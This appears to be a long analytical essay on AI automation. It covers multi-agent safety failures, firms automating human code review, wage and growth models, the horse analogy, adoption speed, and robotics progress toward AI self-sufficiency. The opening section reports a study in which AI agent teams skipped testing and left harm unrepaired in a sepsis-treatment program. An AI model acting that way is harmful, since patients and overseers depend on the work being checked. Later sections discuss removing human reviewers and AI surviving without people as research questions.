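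Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a perfect choice of the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would have cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending.

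When Anthropic's Mythos Preview worked as a team of one manager and eight programmers, its detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than when it worked as a single agent. When the task was recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the team scored only 3 points lower. A company therefore couldn't predict how safely a team would behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

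On the sepsis task, the gap between single agents and teams came mainly from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer concentrated on its own part, and the team was less likely to test the finished program or repair the harm it found. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the average gap. The agents in each team were all copies of one model, so copying alone doesn't give a firm the unity that Patel expects.

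The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This brought the teams' scores on the sepsis task back to the single-agent level, but only partly closed the gap for one model on the news task. Having agents review each other's work or use a group chat didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic models and didn't compare them with human teams. The results are a reason for firms not to remove people too early, but the safety lead was itself an AI agent, so better-organised agents may make some human checks unnecessary.

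### How far firms have removed human review

Software companies are already deciding whether to remove one of the last human steps. Traditionally, someone other than the author reads each code change before the company uses it, but AI now writes code faster than people can read it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations used AI agents to review code that the agents had written.

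*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the proportion reviewed within a day fell. Meta built RADAR, a system that estimates the risk of each change, has an AI model read most of those that qualify, and runs automatic tests. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use.

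Engineers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of serious incidents was one fiftieth as high. This doesn't prove that AI reviews code better than people, because RADAR sends the riskier changes to human reviewers. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify for RADAR review, while the limit for AI tools with a good record is the safest 50%.

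Anthropic went from human approval of code changes to partial automation within months. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its March 2026 launch announcement for its review agents, described approval as "still a human call". In July, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that AI fully reviewed changes to the outer parts of the product, while named people still had to approve changes to its core. Wu said the team was moving towards "a world where humans don't need to be in the loop". Over more than six months of preparation, the team had compared the AI's findings with human reviews and removed people only from files where the AI caught every problem.

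Clinton cites Amdahl's law as the reason for speeding up review. AI writes about 80% of new code at Anthropic, whose engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a popular library for building AI, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers. OpenAI and Anthropic also automate some approvals, but people still review risky changes.

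These companies are removing people from one category of work at a time, so the change is more gradual than the formula suggests for a single process. Suppose every code change takes 10% human work and AI does the rest 100 times faster. Removing the human work from 60% of changes raises the average speed-up from about 9 times to 20 times. Removing it from the other 40% raises the speed-up to 100 times, so the biggest gain still comes last.

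A company can also respond to a long queue by accepting less work. *The Final Bottleneck* cites Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes code changes from people its maintainers don't yet trust and sometimes stops accepting changes from anyone. Turning work away is harder for a business whose competitors don't do the same.

### What could keep people in the process

Even after every planned human step has been automated, errors can make people the bottleneck again. If each of 100 steps works 99% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, the process succeeds only 37% of the time. The blog *just a tourist* adds human corrections to Amdahl's law. If AI does all the work 100 times faster but people have to redo 10% of it at the old speed, the process is only 9 times as fast, about the same as if people had kept that 10% from the start. A company gains from removing people only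 if the AI rarely needs correcting or other AI systems can correct it.

Law can preserve human steps even when AI has made them unnecessary. At Meta, RADAR's review of changes written by people excludes, among other things, code that falls under US financial-reporting law. Anthropic keeps human review for regulated code. If the law required a real review that took 1% of the original time, no AI could make the process more than 100 times as fast. Requiring only a signature would slow it much less. Vidmar (2026), in *Anthropic Turned Off the Human Reviewer. Its Own Numbers Explain Why*, reports that users had approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and argues that approval had become a reflex. In *Looking back from 2041*, most countries still require human directors, who increasingly let AI do their work.

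Customers may also want a person to serve them, in which case that person's time is part of what they are paying for. The formula gives no reason to remove a therapist whose clients want a human to listen to them. It applies better to the therapist's billing and record-keeping, which clients rarely see. So even in services that depend on people, most of the organisation behind them could be automated.

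The obstacle that takes longest to remove may be that organisations have built their records, permissions and software around people. An agent can't take over a decision if the information it needs was never written down. Even Anthropic's team, whose company makes the model, needed more than six months to prepare for automatic review of part of one product. Few organisations seem as well prepared, since only 14% of the people in Kerner's survey said theirs had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. Most of this work comes before the last human step is removed, so a company could spend years rebuilding its systems with little visible effect on its staff, then cut many of their jobs within months. A new company could design its systems for agents from the start.

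## Wages, adoption and the pace of replacement across the economy

People who lose their jobs to AI usually look for other work, and its pay depends on how much AI can do across the economy. While many tasks still need people, automation can raise pay, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Once only a few tasks need people, so many workers compete for them that pay falls. In some economists' models, pay can rise for decades and then collapse within a few years.

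### Pay as machines take over more tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks the tasks people do by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs for each. Adding up numbers takes very little compute, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when they can do every task that people can.

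Each task is of limited use without the others. If machines do nine steps of a job very cheaply, an employer will pay more for someone who can do the tenth. But every automated task also releases workers to compete for the remaining ones. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital does, only while

share of tasks automated < capital / (capital + labour)

Here a unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labour on any task that machines can do. With ten times as much capital as labour, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. The table shows Korinek and Suh's example with that ratio and strongly complementary tasks. Pay and output both start at 1.

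| Tasks automated | Pay | Output | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 6.6 | 7.3 | 91% |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 | 84% |
| 85% | 6.0 | 9.5 | 63% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9% |

If machines took over one percentage point of all tasks each year, pay would rise almost sevenfold over 82 years, then fall back to its starting level in the next nine. Output would keep growing while pay fell, so GDP figures would not show the decline. Labour's share of income would start to fall before pay did.

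The amount of capital is fixed in this example, but companies would build more machines as they found more uses for them. With 100 units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold rises to 99%. Pay therefore depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, this depends on what proportion of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, pay eventually grows by 2% a year if that proportion is 1%, and by 18% a year if it is 9%. Above 9%, investment can't keep up and pay grows more slowly. Above 18%, pay collapses. The values are only illustrative, but they show that workers who gain from automation could lose from it if it happened a little over twice as fast.

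Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining human tasks a year, without end | Rises indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

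In the fourth scenario, pay recovers because investment eventually catches up and makes labour scarce again. Even in the first scenario, if a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, receives 10% of income, pay peaks after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Korinek and Suh find that society could keep pay growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even when machines could do them.

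### A ceiling set by the price of compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies an economy where AGI has arrived and compute keeps growing. In his model, pay can't exceed the cost of the compute that would do the same work. If AI needed $30 of compute to do an hour of an accountant's work, no employer would pay an accountant more than $30 an hour. But the accountant would still earn something, because hiring a person frees compute for other uses.

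Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and judging court cases, doesn't. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may continue to do it too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only if people do it for less than the compute would cost.

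Output then grows with compute while total pay stays bounded, so labour's share of income tends to zero. That share can be no larger than

compute needed to replace all workers / (that amount + compute available)

When the amounts of compute and labour are equal, labour receives at most half of all income. With ten times as much compute as labour, it receives at most 9%. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse used for compute that runs models, labour's maximum share would fall from 91% to 9% in five years.

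That five-year period may still be some way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain's at 10^15 to 10^18. Matching eight billion brains would take 8,000 to 8 million times the world's current capacity, which would take 10 to 17 years to reach if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year. The capacity figure is already out of date, and more efficient software could shorten the wait.

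Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before AI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to and earn their old pay. The argument holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them. The argument also compares workers' future pay with what they would earn in an economy without compute, so it doesn't rule out a large fall from a later peak. In Korinek and Suh's example, pay falls 85% from its peak but still satisfies Restrepo's guarantee, because it ends at its level before automation.

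Whether pay changes gradually or suddenly depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do a task but compute is too expensive, companies automate it gradually as the price falls, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate the task, one breakthrough can let companies replace everyone doing it at once. In that case, pay for workers with a given skill falls sharply when AI learns the last task that needs it. Until then, they may earn unusually high pay because only they can do work that everyone wants to automate.

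### Weak links and slow growth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones accepts that AI may transform the economy but expects it to take decades. He argues that production is a chain of tasks, and that the weakest links limit the whole. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), he and Christopher Tonetti calculate how much GDP would rise if machines could do some of its tasks in unlimited quantities:

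new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here *s* is the share of GDP currently spent on those tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for a third of GDP.

| σ | GDP gain from unlimited software | GDP gain from unlimited cognitive work |
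|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (their preferred value) | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At σ = 0.5, the formula matches the one for a process in which AI finishes its steps instantly and people do the rest. The gain depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy with AI that can do most mental work. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from displaced workers moving into other tasks. Even so, at the preferred value of σ, AI could do all the cognitive work in the economy while GDP rose by less than a fifth, so modest growth is weak evidence that people are keeping their jobs.

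Jones and Tonetti also simulate the next two centuries, assuming that automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

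The historical pattern rests on uncertain data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks companies had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If automation was half as fast as these data indicate, the estimate falls to 0.1 points.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the simulation whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. It predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come sooner. If AI improves itself as quickly as late-2026 forecasts suggest, the historical pattern is a poor guide to how fast weak links disappear. Jones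 and Tonetti's model does include feedback from research, but that feedback works through the whole economy instead of a few AI companies.

Labour's share of income depends mostly on whether AI can do the last few tasks. If AI eventually does everything, all income goes to capital, as in Restrepo's model. If 3% of tasks always need people, automated goods become so cheap that nearly all income goes to labour. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points to a similar effect with computers. US business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at only about 4% of GDP, although almost every office depends on them. If AI follows the historical pattern, average income takes almost the same path for the next 75 years whether AI eventually does all tasks or only 97% of them.

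### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Many economists expect people to keep working even if AI becomes better at everything. Noah Smith bases this on comparative advantage in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a Noahpinion blog post he republished in 2026. Under this principle, each side should do the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose an hour's appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and uses one unit of compute, while one with a human doctor is worth $200. If the same unit of compute could do $2,000 of engineering, using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the human should see the patient despite being a much worse doctor.

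A human doctor's job is safe only while compute is scarce. Suppose companies built so much compute that the amount needed for one AI appointment was worth only $50 in any use. An AI appointment would then cost $50. If a human appointment did a fifth as much good, competition would limit the doctor's fee to about $10.

Smith replies that a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, so there would always be a better use for compute than doing people's work. But in Restrepo's model, doubling compute eventually just doubles output, and the price of a unit of compute settles at a constant level. People then keep a comparative advantage in something, but their pay stops growing. Restrepo also explains why AI wouldn't leave a whole field of essential work to people. If AI did the engineering and people did the medicine, engineering would expand while medicine stayed the same size.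 Medical care would become so expensive that companies would use AI for it too.

Smith says his argument depends on limits that affect AI and not people. Chip production is one, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. Energy and land are different, because people need them to live. If AI made its owners rich enough to outbid everyone else for energy, other people might not be able to afford food. Smith therefore favours laws that limit how much energy and land data centres can use.

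The strongest objection to relying on comparative advantage is that it makes trade worthwhile without guaranteeing that anyone can earn enough to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard model in which each extra worker adds less when land or capital is scarce. Suppose labour receives 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, and a 26% rise in productivity would cancel the loss.

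AI could well raise productivity, so the essay allows that pay might increase for many years after AGI arrives. But productivity can't grow forever, and land stays scarce. In an economy with only human workers, pay can't stay below the cost of food for long, because the workforce would shrink. That limit disappears with AI workers, which need only electricity and hardware. The essay gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends, state payments or charity.

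### American horses

Maxwell Tabarrok argued that AGI wouldn't make human labour worthless. So many replies brought up horses that he responded in *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025). Horses must also have had a comparative advantage in something, yet engines replaced nearly all of them. *Learning more from horse employment history* recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief used horses in 1966 to illustrate what technology might do to workers. Horses were still indispensable in 1910, after decades of rapid technical progress, but by 1960 the US horse population had fallen by 85%.

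*Less Horses*, a 1944 newspaper item, reports that the number of farm horses had fallen every year since the start of 1915, from 21.4 million to 9.3 million. The number of mules did not peak until 1925. The table combines horses and mules. Its figures come from that item, a yearbook entry reproduced in The Twentieth Century's *1939* (2013) and the census figures in USDA's *Horses and Mules*. The counts used different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

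| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million |
| 1930 | 19.1 million |
| 1939 | 15.2 million |
| 1944 | 12.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1954 | 4.1 million |
| 1959 | 2.9 million |

The population shrank by about 3% a year in the 1920s, between 4% and 5% a year in the 1930s and 1940s, and almost 10% a year in the 1950s. The number of animals lost each year stayed between 500,000 and 700,000. The decline looked much more sudden towards the end because a fairly steady loss takes a growing share of a shrinking population.

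Tractors and working animals also had a long parity period. According to Southeast AgNet (2026), the number of tractors grew from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, when they outnumbered horses and mules for the first time in the farm census. The ratio of tractors to animals grew by about 15% a year on average. At that rate, the ratio would take 33 years to go from one tractor per ten animals to ten tractors per animal. Tractors must have matched animals in work done before they matched them in number, because one tractor could replace several horses.

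Horse numbers depended on owners, who could breed fewer horses if they expected to need fewer. Time reported in the 1920s that the Department of Agriculture was advising farmers to breed more mares because it thought the decline in horse numbers had gone too far. The human population doesn't shrink when employers need fewer workers, so a fall in demand for human labour would show up first in pay and employment. Unlike horses, people can also retrain, own shares in the machines, vote for state support and refuse to work for too little.

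The comparison still weakens the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living. Smith's explanation is that horses used city land and human time that had become more valuable elsewhere. An owner kept a working horse only if its work was worth more than its upkeep. Human workers would face a similar problem if AI made land and energy expensive and they had no other income. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that many horses survive today as entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

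### Why adoption might take decades

Even if AI could do most work, employers might take a long time to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects outside AI companies to spread gradually over decades. One reason is that AI may have to learn to handle unusual cases by working in real organisations.

In the conversation Asterisk published, Narayanan added that mistakes do much more harm in some jobs than in others. A reader can spot and ignore an error in an AI-written research report, but a shopping agent can spend a customer's money on the wrong thing. Narayanan thought this explained why research tools were already useful when shopping agents weren't. As far as he could see, more computing power alone hadn't made agents reliable enough.

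Narayanan also expects jobs to change as AI improves. A job is a bundle of tasks, so when AI takes over some of them, employers redefine the job around the rest. Radiology fits this pattern. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones thinks automating three quarters of a job can raise its pay because people become more productive at the rest. He thinks automating all of it lowers pay, and he expects this to happen to Uber drivers.

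History also suggests that AI will change the economy slowly. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to do so. Average US income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through every major invention. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that organisations and political systems can be weak links too, because they have to change before new technology is much use.

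Cotra replies in Asterisk that slow adoption elsewhere may not matter much if AI companies mainly use AI to build better AI. Replacing every worker in cautious fields such as medicine and law could take a very long time, but the first dramatic effects could come from the fastest adopters, and harmful uses wouldn't have to wait for regulators or reluctant customers. Narayanan agrees that companies are heading for a world in which they can't compete without AI, but expects the change to come gradually over decades. He compares doing without AI to running a company without the internet, while Cotra thinks this dependence could leave human chief executives only nominally in charge.

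The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. Adoption has been fast in software development at companies such as Meta and Anthropic, which can test a change automatically and undo it if it fails. Elsewhere the economic effects remained small even after GPT-5.2 matched human experts on well-specified office tasks. Narayanan's point about mistakes with serious consequences explains this difference well. The difference also fits Cotra's concern, because AI research depends heavily on software.

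Narayanan told Cotra that he would change his mind if AI companies let their own systems lead teams, choose suppliers and move large sums of money, which he would consider very strong evidence for sudden effects on the rest of the world. Companies now let AI approve some code changes without a person, which is a step in that direction but trusts AI with a much narrower task.

Labour's share of income has fallen, but AI can't explain much of the fall so far. In Jones and Tonetti's data for US private business, labour received 65% of income in 1950, 67% in both 1975 and 2000, and 58% in 2023. Most of that drop came before companies began to use large language models widely. Labour's share hardly changed between 1950 and 2000, even though the share of tasks that machines do rose from 33% to 72% by Jones and Tonetti's estimate. Their estimate for 2023 is 81%, close to the 82% at which pay peaks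 in Korinek and Suh's example. But the peak depends on how much capital there is, so this doesn't mean that pay is about to peak.

### Signs of a fall to come

Rising pay and ordinary GDP growth are compatible with both slow change and a coming collapse, so other measures are needed to tell the two apart. One is the cost of using AI to do a whole job reliably, even if no employer would yet pay it. Narayanan said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built a reliable shopping or wedding-planning agent, however slow and expensive, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. If the agent cost 100 times as much as a person and running costs fell tenfold a year, it would match the person's cost in two years. If running costs fell 3.2-fold a year, it would take four.

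An agent that can do a job but is still too expensive to use would give employers and workers a rough date to prepare for. There is less warning when no agent can do the job at any price, because a breakthrough could replace people immediately. Tests of AI should therefore report what the failures have in common and what each success costs. If agents keep failing at the same parts of a job for years while they get much better at the rest, those parts are probably real weak links. If the failures keep getting fewer, high pay for the remaining specialists may be the temporary premium in Restrepo's model.

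Youth employment is likely to change before total employment does, because an employer can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Suppose people start work at 22, stay for 40 years and are spread evenly across those ages. If employers stopped hiring 22-year-olds, nobody under 26 would have a job after four years, but total employment would have fallen by only 10%. Recessions also reduce hiring, so the useful comparison is between young people in jobs that AI can do and people of the same age in other jobs. A wider gap would be more worrying if pay for experienced workers in the same field then began to fall, since that would suggest that AI was replacing their skills too.

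Labour's share of income could also give some warning. In Korinek and Suh's example, it falls from nearly 100% to 84% by the time pay peaks. But it can fall for other reasons, and it moved little in the US during 50 years of automation. A rapid fall in the industries that use AI most would be a clearer sign if investment there also failed to keep up with automation. Software is the obvious industry to check first. If industries where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine and transport, then began to adopt AI within months of it becoming reliable, Narayanan's reasons for expecting decades of adjustment would no longer apply.

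## How long AI would still need human hands

AI that designed chips better than any engineer would still need people if only people could mine the quartz, repair the power lines and fix the machines in the chip factory. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, AI research effort could grow from a tenth of human research effort to ten times human effort in less than three years. Physical work could take far longer to automate, because building a robot takes metal, motors and a factory, while running another copy of a program takes only an available chip.

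### What AI would need to survive without people

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This is harder to meet than her adequacy milestone because the population also has to grow. At first, the systems could fit more copies onto existing chips by making their software more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power plants. They would also need robots that could repair all of this and each other.

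AI's self-sufficiency depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do. A system might be able to run the power grid but fail to survive because people had never given it enough robots. Cotra expects the delay between capability and installation to be short, because she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold back adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable.

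### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving. If AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, it would still depend on human physical work for roughly another decade on Cotra's forecast and half a century on Lee's.

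Lee bases much of his caution on how slowly simpler robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits slowed their spread. Waymo's driverless cars also work, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and win approval in more places.

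These examples are good evidence about robots that compete with cheap human labour. They are weaker evidence about chip production, where demand already strains the largest manufacturer, TSMC, and where a company that could expand faster would earn far more than a lunch delivery service.

### Whether hands or control hold robots back

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots can handle objects nearly as well as people. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record the signals behind human dexterity, so robots lack the data to learn it. Cotra leans towards the view that current robots' bodies are adequate but their control is not.

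In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) sides with Cotra. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Crude hands can evidently do skilled work under good control. But Binder concedes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, so these examples don't show that such hands can compete with human ones on cost.

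A better test keeps the robot the same and changes the AI that controls it. The robotics company XDOF does this with two-armed robots and 16 tasks, each attempted 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Better control alone more than doubled the success rate, so the robots' bodies can't have been the main obstacle at 20%, though they might become the main obstacle by 80%.

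Progress has sped up on other tests too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that the best system's odds of beating an older one rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

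Household work shows how uneven the new skills are. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, including every attempt at playing a toy piano and fitting parts onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

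Speed and cost matter as much as success. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. It is also too large to run on board a robot, which would probably need a smaller model in case its internet connection failed. Playground calculates that if progress continues as fast as it has since September, the best system will be able to complete 90% of the hardest tasks in one major test on real robots within a year. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12, which is what a person paid $30 an hour earns in 24 minutes. At that price, the robot would be cheaper only for tasks that take a person longer than 24 minutes.

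Google DeepMind tested its specialised robotics model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate, but notes that DeepMind disclosed neither the number of trials nor the speed of the line. At that rate, one attempt in 25 fails, and someone has to notice and correct it. Laboratory results varied more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, but from 0% to only 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

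### Repair and the number of robots

None of these tests measures how long a robot lasts. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. If production is steady, the number of robots at work is

robots in use = robots made per year × average working life in years

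Building ten million robots a year would keep 100 million in use if each lasted ten years, 10 million if each lasted one year, and fewer than 200,000 if each lasted a week. Lee allows that a robot's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. For example, cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

Cotra asked whether production could be expected to double every year once robots with good enough bodies existed. Starting from 10,000 a year, doubling gives about 10 million a year after ten years. Ignoring wear, the total would pass 100 million in year 13 and a billion in year 16. Lee expects the step from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion practical robots to take 10 to 20 years. The two therefore disagree much less about how fast manufacturing would grow than about whether that growth has started. Cotra thinks today's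 humanoids may be the beginning, while Lee thinks a good prototype doesn't exist yet.

Production of humanoid robots has already passed 10,000 a year. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the figure for the base year. ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), a Russian report on the same firm's latest count, puts shipments at more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. The table projects that total forward at three growth rates. The slowest is based on a forecast of 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030, reported by TechNode (2026).

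| Yearly growth after 2026 | Production reaches 10 million a year | Total made passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2036 | 2039 |
| Doubling | 2034 | 2036 |
| Tripling | 2031 | 2033 |

Humanoid production grew fast in 2026, but the growth came from competitors of AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, whose own monthly output hardly rose during most of the year. AgiBot had made 5,000 humanoids by the end of 2025 and 10,000 about three months later, according to Liao in *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point*. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts the total at 20,000 in September, so AgiBot made about 1,700 robots a month in both periods. AgiBot told the newspaper that building a prototype, designing for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges",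 which is close to Lee's view.

Most humanoids also don't yet do the work that would keep an AI population running. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. TechNode reported a share above 70% for industrial and commercial uses in the same months, perhaps because robots performing in theme parks were counted as commercial. Shipments alone are therefore a poor measure of how much human labour robots replace.

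### What chip workers know

Dexterous robots would still need to know how to do the work. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from failing.

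Cotra replies that companies could train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappeared, because automating the work would be profitable. Future AI might also be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wonders how large the profit would be. He suspects chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to repair machines, so replacing those workers might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories, since TSMC isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects.

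The profit motive is probably strong enough to automate chip factories. It is weaker for their thousands of suppliers, which make valves, chemicals and spare parts, because training an AI for each job might never be worth the money. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. Her forecast therefore depends on robots learning new jobs quickly, which tests of ten or sixteen set tasks barely measure.

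### Routes that don't need humanoids

Most automation so far has used machines that look nothing like people. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, notes that most industrial robots in Chinese factories are fixed, single-purpose machines and that humanoids are a tiny part of robot production. Lee expects this to continue because specialised robots are cheaper and sturdier. He thinks a company would automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person to carry parts to the robot or unload the self-driving truck. He watches humanoids in particular because rapid progress in other robots would still leave people with an essential role. Cotra would count any machine that takes over more of the supply chain as progress towards self-sufficiency.

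Binder argues that the last few per cent look hard partly because people designed workplaces for human hands. A robot with a drill built into its arm, for example, doesn't need fingers to grip one.

Cotra also takes seriously a route that doesn't depend on robots. AI far more intelligent than any scientist might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to reproduce themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades to develop. He notes that aircraft outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. This route has no production trend to extrapolate, so it widens the range of possible dates, and robot statistics can't be used to narrow it.

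### Robots that build robots

Factories run by people can add robots only as fast as the supply of workers, machines and money allows. Today an economy gains little from building factories it has no workers to staff, and it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. If robots could do all the work of making more robots, including the mining and construction, industry could expand by reinvesting its own output, a process called the "industrial explosion".

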